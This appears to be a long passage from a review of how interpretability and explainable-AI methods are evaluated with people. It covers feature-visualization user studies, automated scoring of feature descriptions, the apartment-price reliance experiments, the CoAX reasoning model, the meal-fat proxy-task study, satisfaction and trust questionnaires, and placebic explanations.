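Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of each pixel's effect, and η sets the size of the step. R(x) is a penalty for unwanted properties such as speckle, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Without a penalty or similar constraint, the result tends to be a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a viewer. Designers therefore use regularization to steer the process towards readable pictures. Besides adding penalties, they may shift or rotate the picture slightly at random between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement. So the finished picture depends partly on the unit and partly on the designers' idea of a readable picture, and a viewer cannot separate the two influences.

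A much simpler alternative is to search a collection for the photographs that activate the unit most. Photographs are easy to read but can be ambiguous. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, since the two nearly always appear together. A generated picture can show eyes without the rest of the face, so advocates of feature visualization expected it to isolate what causes the activation.

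### Natural science as a standard of evidence

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defended a way of studying networks that relied heavily on these images. The team, then at OpenAI, observed that the field had no agreed way to judge its results. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, borrowed from natural science, in which researchers would treat the network as a biologist treats an organism, make specific claims about it, and try to prove them false. For example, someone who claims to understand a small group of connected units should be able to predict what editing the connections will change.

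Their main example was a family of early-layer units that they called curve detectors. Feature visualization of these units produced curves, and the photographs that activated them most also contained curves at the expected angle. The team then drew artificial curves and found that each unit responded only near its own angle. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one unit stopped responding and the next one in the family started. They also wrote a set of connections by hand, based on their account of how the detection worked, and the hand-written version behaved much like the original.

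Feature visualization supplied only one of the team's seven arguments, and several of the others could have contradicted it. This is a demanding standard, and arguably a better test of a claim about curve detectors than asking volunteers. It also takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and they concede that some of their checks are laborious for units that respond to more abstract things, such as dogs' heads.

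Olah and Jermyn extended the argument to measurement in general in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They think a young field should distrust its own metrics, because a number can be measured carefully without tracking the property that matters. In their own work, summary statistics made a new training technique look promising until they inspected the features it produced. For qualitative evidence, they propose a test called the signal of structure. A pattern counts as a real finding if it is too complex to be chance and could not have come from the measuring instrument or any source other than the thing being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test, but some heatmaps fail it because most of their structure comes from the photograph underneath.

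Olah and Jermyn count DeepDream pictures, close relatives of feature visualizations, among the successes. The case is weaker for heavily regularized images, because their structure could also come from the designers' rules. Even a clear pass would show only that the network contains something orderly, not that a person who looks at the picture forms the right belief about the unit. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

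Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, objected mainly that a striking picture produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. One of their examples, which they credit to Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random static. A program searching for the input that activates this neuron most may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates it in practice.

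Leavitt and Morcos also doubted that single units were the right thing to visualize. A viewer who sees a clear picture of a dog's ear easily assumes that the unit has one well-defined function and that the network depends on it. In earlier work, they had trained networks while penalising units for responding selectively to particular classes of image. The networks worked largely without such units, and some performed better. An accurate picture of one unit may therefore reveal little about the network.

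Both sides wanted falsifiable claims, but they disagreed about how much an untested image should count as evidence. Leavitt and Morcos added that methods intended to inform people should be tested in controlled experiments with people.

Some researchers have since made the natural-science standard part of how they define the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, agree with much of Leavitt and Morcos's criticism and think that many current claims about features still fall short of this standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar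 one. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature associated with refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

### The first controlled test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people a forward-simulation task for single units. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated a unit strongly, and the other showed nine that activated it very weakly. Participants had to choose which of two new photographs, shown in the middle, would also activate the unit strongly. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or pictures generated with the code and settings of Olah and colleagues' 2017 version of the method.

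The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 units. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, with no reference images, so the generated images clearly conveyed something about the units. But accuracy was 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

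A second experiment, with ten experts and 13 lay participants, varied the presentation and used a larger set of units. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with generated images in all four formats. When they saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% with generated images and 73% with photographs. With the full set of 18 references, accuracy with photographs was 91%, almost the same as in the first experiment, but accuracy with generated images fell to 72%. The advantage of photographs was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second, so its size is less certain than its direction.

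Experts did not perform statistically significantly better than lay participants. The groups had only 10 and 13 people, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. The experts knew about convolutional networks but had not necessarily used feature visualization. The result is encouraging for researchers who want to recruit lay participants for similar tasks, but it is weak evidence about people who have spent months examining the units of one network.

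Published examples of feature visualization are often hand-picked, so Borowski and colleagues also compared nine units chosen for their clarity with 36 chosen at random. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the hand-picked units, and photographs still helped participants more than the generated pictures did. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the generated pictures were, and their average rating was near neutral. Some found the pictures exhausting to interpret.

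The most important limitation is the choice of photographs. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they used photographs from the two extremes of each unit's range. The strongly activating ones came from roughly the top 110 of 50,000. A unit also responds moderately to thousands of photographs, and the experiment did not test whether people could predict those responses.

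One could also object that the comparison favoured photographs, because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, but participants may still have succeeded by matching superficial features. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' ears and its top photographs all show dogs on grass, someone who picks the picture with grass will be right without having learned anything about ears.

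The generated images also activated the unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the generation process early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The readable images therefore show the unit at a level of activation that no ordinary photograph produces, which may be one reason they were a poorer guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

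### Testing for causes

Questions from reviewers and audience members about causal understanding led the team to a second study. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Picking the picture with grass no longer works, because both copies show the same scene. If generated images isolate causes, they should have an advantage in this task.

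The researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers for each of five conditions: generated images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no references. The table compares the main results with those of the earlier study.

| Task | Generated images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 18 references, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
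| The same, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the second task, photographs no longer had an advantage, but generated images did not have the expected advantage either. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with each of the four kinds of reference image, compared with 60% with none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the gain over having no explanation "explanation utility". For generated images, it was about 30 percentage points in the first task and 7 in the second.

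Even the 7 points may overstate what participants learned about the units. Someone who ignored the references and always chose the copy in which the main object was least hidden would have been right about 63% of the time. So would someone who chose the copy whose patch covered the plainest area, such as blue sky.

The lack of a difference between methods could also mean that the task was too hard to reveal one. Two of the researchers who had designed the experiment took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Accuracy tended to rise when the two patches differed more in their effects, which suggests that many trials had little difference to detect. The study is still a serious problem for the claim that generated images give people special insight into causes, but it does not show that the images contain no causal information.

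### Larger networks and automated scores

By 2023 vision networks had grown far beyond InceptionV1, and there was some reason to hope their units would be easier to understand, because a larger network has room to give each concept its own unit instead of packing several into one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. They found no benefit from larger networks or larger training sets. The newest designs scored somewhat lower than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

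Photographs again helped participants more than generated images did on every network where the team compared the two. Generated images were much more helpful for a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still far more helpful. Participants who saw photographs as references averaged around 80% accuracy across the networks. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose test photographs with less extreme activations, which confirms that the original choice had made the units look easier to understand than they are.

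The team published the responses so that others could develop automated measures and check them against human answers. Such measures are appealing because a single study can need more than 1,900 participants to cover a few hundred units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a program that converts the example images for a unit into numerical representations of their meaning and computes, among other measures, how clear their common theme is. The paper also reports user studies that tested whether these measures agree with human perception. Close agreement would support using the measures to find units whose examples look coherent to people, but it would not show that people can predict how those units will respond to a new image.

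Researchers who study language models have automated the prediction task. In the usual procedure, as described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one language model writes a short description of what activates a unit, and a model then uses the description to make predictions that a program can check. OpenAI introduced a version in 2023 in which GPT-4 made the predictions. The research group EleutherAI later cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by asking the simpler question of whether a given text activates the unit at all.

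*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes one such test. The model receives the description and a document divided into short pieces of text, and rates how well each piece fits the description, for example from 0 to 9. The unit's score is the correlation between these ratings and its real activations. The paper examines structural shortcuts, which are regularities in the evaluation data that could let a scorer do well without using the description. Similarly, people achieved 60% in the covering task with no reference images. Both tests therefore need a baseline from a scorer that has not seen the explanation.

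### What an earlier test would have changed

The two-photograph task measured something narrower than how researchers used the images. Participants saw a unit briefly and made a choice, whereas Olah and colleagues used the images to form a hypothesis, which they then checked against photographs, artificial stimuli and the network's connections. Images that are a poor basis for quick predictions can still be a good source of hypotheses. None of these experiments measured whether researchers with the images found more true facts about a network than researchers without them.

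The mixed condition in the covering experiment, with five photographs and four generated images, was the closest to practice. The researchers included it because people commonly look at both kinds of image together, and they hoped it would combine the strengths of each. Participants did no better with the mix than with either kind alone. This is some evidence that the earlier test did not fail only because it separated the two, although the difficulty of the task limits what the result can show.

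An early test would have been feasible. The first experiment needed ten people, a trained network and a set of photographs, and the claim that generated images isolate causes better than photographs was specific enough to test as soon as someone had made it. But the generated images of 2009 would probably have done worse than photographs, since even the more refined ones did worse in 2020. If researchers had treated that result as a reason to stop, they would have lost one of the tools that helped to identify curve detectors.

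The main benefit of testing earlier would have been to give designers a better goal than appearance. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues observe that designers had refined the process to produce the best-looking images, mostly on a single network. With earlier tests, they could have tried to improve how well people predict a unit's behaviour from the images. Testing every adjustment would have demanded a lot of time from participants, who spent more than 81 hours on the covering study and its pilots. But occasional comparisons with photographs would have shown that the better-looking images were still less informative than the photographs.

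The late result improved the testing more than the method. It led to the covering experiment, the comparison of nine networks and a public set of human answers for calibrating automated scores. Borowski and colleagues had asked designers to produce images that beat photographs, and there is little sign that anyone has. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does include human judgements of a new way of generating images. For 100 randomly chosen features, four people and two AI models described what the images had in common and rated their clarity, without knowing which method had produced each set. The new method scored higher than two other image generators. Testing a method when it first appears is a change from 2009. But raters can agree about a clear picture that misrepresents the feature, so the study doesn't show whether the new images would help anyone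 predict what the network does.

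## Predicting an apartment-price model and catching its mistakes

A person who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Researchers often assume that a model is easier to understand if it uses few features and people can see how it works. The team varied both properties and recorded what people did.

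### The same predictions in four presentations

The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of facts about an apartment, based on sales on New York's Upper West Side. The simpler version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version kept these numbers and added terms for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The two versions were almost equally accurate. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the team chose ordinary test apartments on which the two versions' rounded predictions agreed, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. Some participants saw the model's numbers and others did not, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

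For the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 250 people saw each of the four presentations, and about 250 more had no model. After practicing on ten apartments with the real sale prices, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

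These answers provide three outcomes. Let m be the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, and e the participant's own estimate of the price. The first outcome, |m − g|, measures how well the participant predicts the model. The second, |m − e|, measures how closely the participant follows it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely was wise. The third outcome is |m − e| on the last two apartments, which were chosen to make the model err. A large difference there suggested that the participant had noticed the mistake.

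The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The team exploited this in one of the two misleading apartments, an invented one-bedroom home with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

### Prediction, reliance and error detection

The version of the paper published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment.

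| Presentation | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

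As the team expected, the visible two-feature model was by far the easiest to predict. The team also expected people to follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed it less closely, by only $4,000, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated their confidence in the visible model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this did not lead them to follow it more closely.

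Having a model helped participants a lot. They would have done even better by copying its predictions, which were off by about $180,000 on average for these apartments.

On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not. The difference was small, about 0.19 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistics. The other misleading apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by 83%. There, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, but participants who saw the workings made larger errors in estimating the actual sale price. Participants with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than those with one.

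New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The main results were the same, but the effect of visibility on the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

The outcomes differ because they require different knowledge. Participants can predict this model's price with a little arithmetic once they can see the formula. To decide how far to follow the model, they have to compare its accuracy with their own, and every participant who had a model saw the same record of its accuracy during practice. To catch the bathroom mistake, they have to look at the apartment and recall that few buyers want three bathrooms and one bedroom. A participant who has learned the formula perfectly can still calculate the model's mistaken price without noticing that it is wrong.

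### Testing the information-overload explanation

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of reliance, called weight of advice. It is how far a person moves toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Because the measure requires a first estimate, participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed.

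Again, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But this planned comparison changed both visibility and the number of features, so opposite effects could cancel out. The appendix reports visibility separately, and its statistics imply that people who saw the workings moved further towards the model in this experiment (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, they stayed slightly further from it on ordinary apartments (p = 0.02). Visibility seems to have affected reliance, but not in a consistent direction.

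More surprisingly, seeing the model's formula no longer made its mistakes harder to catch. The team proposed two reasons. One was information overload. A screen full of numbers may distract people from an odd apartment, but participants in the third experiment had already studied each apartment before the numbers appeared. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who could see the simple formula guessed the prediction accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see the model guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the strange layout.

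If anchoring were the whole explanation, asking participants to guess the model's prediction would have caused their failure to catch its mistakes. The fourth experiment therefore left out the guess. It had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a red warning that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one had only 350 square feet.

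Without the warning, participants who saw the workings again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, by about 0.37 standard deviations on the first apartment and 0.35 on the second, which was smaller and stranger. The effect therefore does not require people to anchor on their own guess. With the warning, the difference fell to zero on the first apartment and to about 0.16 on the second, which was no longer significant. A rough calculation from the reported statistics shows that the drop from 0.35 to 0.16 could easily be chance.

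The result fits the overload explanation, but it also fits others. Seeing three bathrooms priced at $350,000 each may make a high total look justified, and a warning would counteract that too. If overload were the cause, people would probably catch fewer mistakes with the visible eight-feature model, which puts many more numbers on the screen. The team saw no strong effect of the number of features on catching mistakes, so it dropped the larger model from the fourth experiment. A more direct test would vary the amount of irrelevant detail while keeping the formula the same.

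Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, or hide a model's workings until someone asks to see them. They tested a version of the first idea, but they wrote the warnings themselves for apartments they already knew were unusual. A system in real use would have to find such cases and would sometimes raise false alarms.

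The experiments used one kind of model and lay participants who were paid the same however accurate they were. People with other goals may get more from a visible model. For example, the researchers used the visible bathroom figure to work out which apartments the model would misprice, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. Their results are evidence against showing the formula to everyone by default, but a developer looking for faults has good reason to want it.

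### What preregistration prevents

The team preregistered every experiment. Before collecting data, they filed a dated record of their hypotheses and main analyses, which anyone can compare with the published paper.

An experiment with several presentations, measures and apartments offers many possible comparisons. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the significant results would make chance findings look like real effects. Preregistration makes this selection visible. It also stops researchers from presenting a surprise as a prediction or quietly dropping a prediction that failed.

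In this study, the team had registered their failed prediction about following the model in advance. They had also expected visible workings to help people catch mistakes, but registered only that the groups would differ. After the first experiment suggested the opposite, they registered that direction for the second, and results from new participants confirmed it. That confirmation is stronger evidence than the original unexpected result. The paper labels other results as coming from analyses chosen after the team saw the data, including the finding that the visible eight-feature model did worst on all three measures in the table above.

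Preregistration cannot make a task realistic or a comparison informative. For example, the preregistered test of reliance still changed two properties at once.

### A model of how people read explanations

The researchers in the apartment experiments had to infer people's reasoning from their answers. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied people's reasoning directly and then built a computer model of it. They began with a formative study in which 20 undergraduates thought aloud while predicting an AI system's decisions. The data were tables with five attributes per case, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity, and the system sorted each case into one of two classes.

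Some participants saw feature attributions drawn as bars in two colours, one for each class, and chose the class with more of its colour. Others saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute affected the prediction but not which class it favoured. Some of these participants recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes, and some tried to work out which class each attribute favoured and add up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's actual values, which is unreliable because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Some became confused, gave up on the explanation, and watched the same few attributes every time, as people without explanations did.

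The researchers then ran a larger online study with three datasets. They excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, which left 335. Participants practised on ten cases per session and then predicted the system's decisions with and without the explanations on screen. The table gives the percentage of decisions they predicted correctly.

| Data | Never saw explanations | Importance scores on screen | Importance scores removed | Attributions on screen | Attributions removed |
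|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68 | 80 | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Forest type | 58 | 62 | 59 | 95 | 57 |
| Wine quality | 61 | 65 | 69 | 84 | 67 |

The high scores with attributions on screen are weak evidence of understanding, because the bars add up at least roughly to the system's output and a participant can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal's design had prevented this. The columns for removed explanations are a better test of what people learned. Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend that people who had practised with explanations still did significantly better after the explanations were removed, but their detailed results show a significant advantage in only one of the six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data.

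CoAX offers a reason why so little carried over. It treats a participant as someone who remembers earlier cases and compares new ones with them. The similarity between a new case and a remembered one is

S = e^(−αd) / √t

where d is the difference between the two cases on the attributes the person attends to, t is the time since the person saw the earlier case, and α sets how much differences matter. Cases that have faded too far drop out. The chance of choosing a class is that class's share of the total similarity. Each strategy is a variant of this procedure with different attributes or scores in memory, except that a person who can see attributions only has to add up the bars.

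The researchers estimated each participant's strategy by fitting these variants to their answers. When attributions disappeared, only 32–65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, still fitted the adding strategy, and in the rest people seemed to go back to watching a few fixed attributes. With importance scores on screen, 22–35% of sessions fitted a strategy that ignored the scores. On this account, explanations fail partly because people forget what they saw and partly because they have to invent a way of reading a format without directions. The estimates are indirect, since each rests on 18 two-way choices, and random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

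The average accuracy of CoAX's virtual participants correlated almost perfectly with that of the real ones across conditions (r = 0.988). However, the researchers had tuned the model on the same people's answers, which makes the result less impressive. Accuracy can also be consistently too high or too low despite a high correlation. On the income data, the virtual participants without explanations scored 61%, against 68% for people. CoAX assigned higher probabilities to individuals' actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did. But on a measure that penalises complexity, two of the three beat it when attributions were shown, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best.

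Rawshan and colleagues propose using CoAX for early trials that would be expensive with people, such as comparing several explanation methods or numbers of attributes. They say that firm conclusions still need real user studies, and one of their virtual experiments shows why. Adding attributes made the simulated predictions more accurate when attributions were on screen, whereas real participants in the apartment study found the visible eight-feature model the hardest to predict. The tasks differ, since the apartment formula required multiplication, but CoAX also does not represent the effort of reading a crowded screen. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a related model, CoXAM, that considers both reasoning time and accuracy when selecting a strategy.

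Virtual participants of this kind have an advantage over language models simulating users, because a researcher can inspect the reasoning steps that produced each answer. But CoAX covers only forward simulation. In a trial of the four apartment-price presentations, it could at best have identified the visible two-feature model as the easiest to predict, and would not have shown that visibility made the bathroom mistake harder to catch.

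## Judging fat in meals, and how easier tasks and ratings mislead

In the first apartment experiments, participants predicted the model's price and then gave their own estimate in the same session, so one task could influence the other. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the prediction and decision tasks to separate groups. They tested whether forward simulation, which costs less than a study of realistic decisions, leads to the same conclusions about an explanation. They also tested whether people make better decisions with the explanations they trust and prefer.

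Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. An AI system seemed to answer the same question, but the researchers had simulated its answers to control its mistakes. It was right about 18 meals and wrong about six, and the mistakes came at the same points in the sequence for everyone.

Each participant who received explanations saw one kind for 12 meals and another kind for the other 12. One kind, which the team called inductive because the reader works from particular cases to a conclusion, showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. The other kind, which the team called deductive because the reader starts from general facts about ingredients, listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation offered a clue that it was. In one case, the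 explanation listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

In the prediction experiment, 183 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

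| Result | Similar meals shown | Ingredients listed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting: participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
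| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version that showed similar meals. People who had to make the decision trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients, yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. They therefore agreed with 52% of the AI's mistakes when they saw ingredients and 37% when they saw similar meals.

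Researchers can see this difference only if they score the AI's mistakes separately, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the misleading apartments. The AI was right three times out of four, and in those cases participants did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. Overall accuracy, calculated from the table, was therefore about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients.

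Participants who saw explanations of either kind gave 74% correct answers, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations. Those with no AI got 46% right, slightly worse than guessing. Even with explanations, participants did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but both were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The team also repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

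It is less clear that the prediction task was misleading. Participants in the prediction experiment preferred to be shown similar meals, which also turned out to be better for catching mistakes, but those in the decision experiment preferred the worse option. Prediction accuracy gave no reason to choose either option. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ratings, even those given after a realistic task, than against forward simulation.

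The prediction experiment also lacked a baseline group without explanations. Participants could have matched the AI on about 75% of the meals by always giving the true answer, which they could work out from the fat content on the screen, but they averaged 64%. So there is little sign that either kind of explanation taught people how the AI behaved, and the two may have tied only because neither worked.

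Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People who have to predict the AI's output must study the explanation, so they prefer the easier kind, whereas people making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In the prediction experiment, 61% of participants said that the ingredient lists required more thinking. The team suspects that many people making decisions skipped the ingredient lists, and that some thought the AI more competent because its explanations looked demanding. This is plausible, but the team asked about mental demand only in the prediction experiment. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, only the people making predictions knew the true fat content, so they didn't need the AI's help.

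### When participants think aloud

The team then invited 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the decisions from the decision experiment in person while thinking aloud. The results were nevertheless closer to those of the prediction experiment. Eight participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals, nine said they trusted it more, and ten found it easier to understand.

Buçinca and colleagues think talking changed how participants behaved. People who have to describe their reasoning aloud can hardly ignore the explanation, so they may analyse it more carefully than they would in silence. Other researchers deliberately encourage this attention, for instance by asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

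If the true rate of preferring similar meals were still 37%, as it was online, eight or more of 11 participants would prefer them only about 2% of the time. The difference probably wasn't due to chance, but talking may not have caused it. These participants were also students in a room with a researcher, while the online participants were paid workers at home. A second group making the same decisions silently in the room would have separated the effect of talking from the effects of these other differences.

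In the think-aloud sessions, many participants said that mistakes were easier to spot when they saw similar meals, yet they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often in that condition, the opposite of the main online result. Some had not noticed that the main photograph showed a different food from the other four. Too few people took part to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat one kind of explanation as generally better for catching mistakes. Thinking aloud is still useful for discovering strategies, as in the work behind CoAX, provided that researchers check afterwards whether people use the same strategies when they work silently.

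### What satisfaction and trust questionnaires measure

The meal experiments used single statements, such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Psychologists usually prefer several statements on the same subject, because one careless or odd answer then matters less. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a questionnaire of this sort for DARPA's explainable-AI programme.

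On their Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) after working with a system. Four statements cover whether the person understands from the explanation how the system works and finds the explanation satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The other four cover whether the explanation shows how to use the system, serves the person's goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets the person judge when to trust the system and when not to.

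Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel they understand. The scale therefore measures a feeling, even where a statement on it describes an ability. A participant in the meal study could have agreed strongly that the ingredient lists showed when to trust the AI, and then accepted half of its mistakes.

To check the scale, the team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The team dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Answers to the remaining statements agreed well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1). This means that the statements measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show that they measure understanding.

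A more direct check tested whether people give better explanations higher scores. Eight volunteers rated good explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation, along with deliberately bad ones that were sparse and contained errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. The published scale's eight statements add up to at most 40, so the volunteers presumably used another version or scoring method. A scale that separates good explanations from flawed ones may still fail to separate two that look competent when only one of them helps.

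Trust questionnaires have an extra difficulty, because more trust is better only if the system deserves it. The simplest ask whether people trust a system's output and would follow its advice. A widely used one by Jian and colleagues includes statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable". Hoffman and colleagues wanted trust measures that could also detect justified mistrust, and they advised researchers to repeat them during a study, since trust changes with experience. In their account, satisfying explanations should improve people's understanding, which should improve their performance. They proposed measuring all three, rather than using satisfaction in place of performance tests.

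Adding rating questions may also produce less information than it seems to. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and other qualities. The average ratings mostly rose and fell together. Good explanations may have all of these qualities at once, or people may form one overall impression and report it several times.

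### Explanations with no content

In a psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. Psychologists call such a reason placebic, after the placebo in a drug trial.

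Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people with backgrounds in information technology to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On most trust questions, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 or above with either real or empty ones.

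When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a difference of none against four could be chance (p is about 0.09), and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically. The supposedly empty explanation also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

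Their advice does not depend on these numbers. They suggest that studies include a group given empty explanations as well as a group given none. If people given real explanations do better only than the group given none, the benefit may come from the presence of text rather than its content. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used such a control with language models in place of readers, and found that the presence of text raised the models' stated confidence whatever the text contained.

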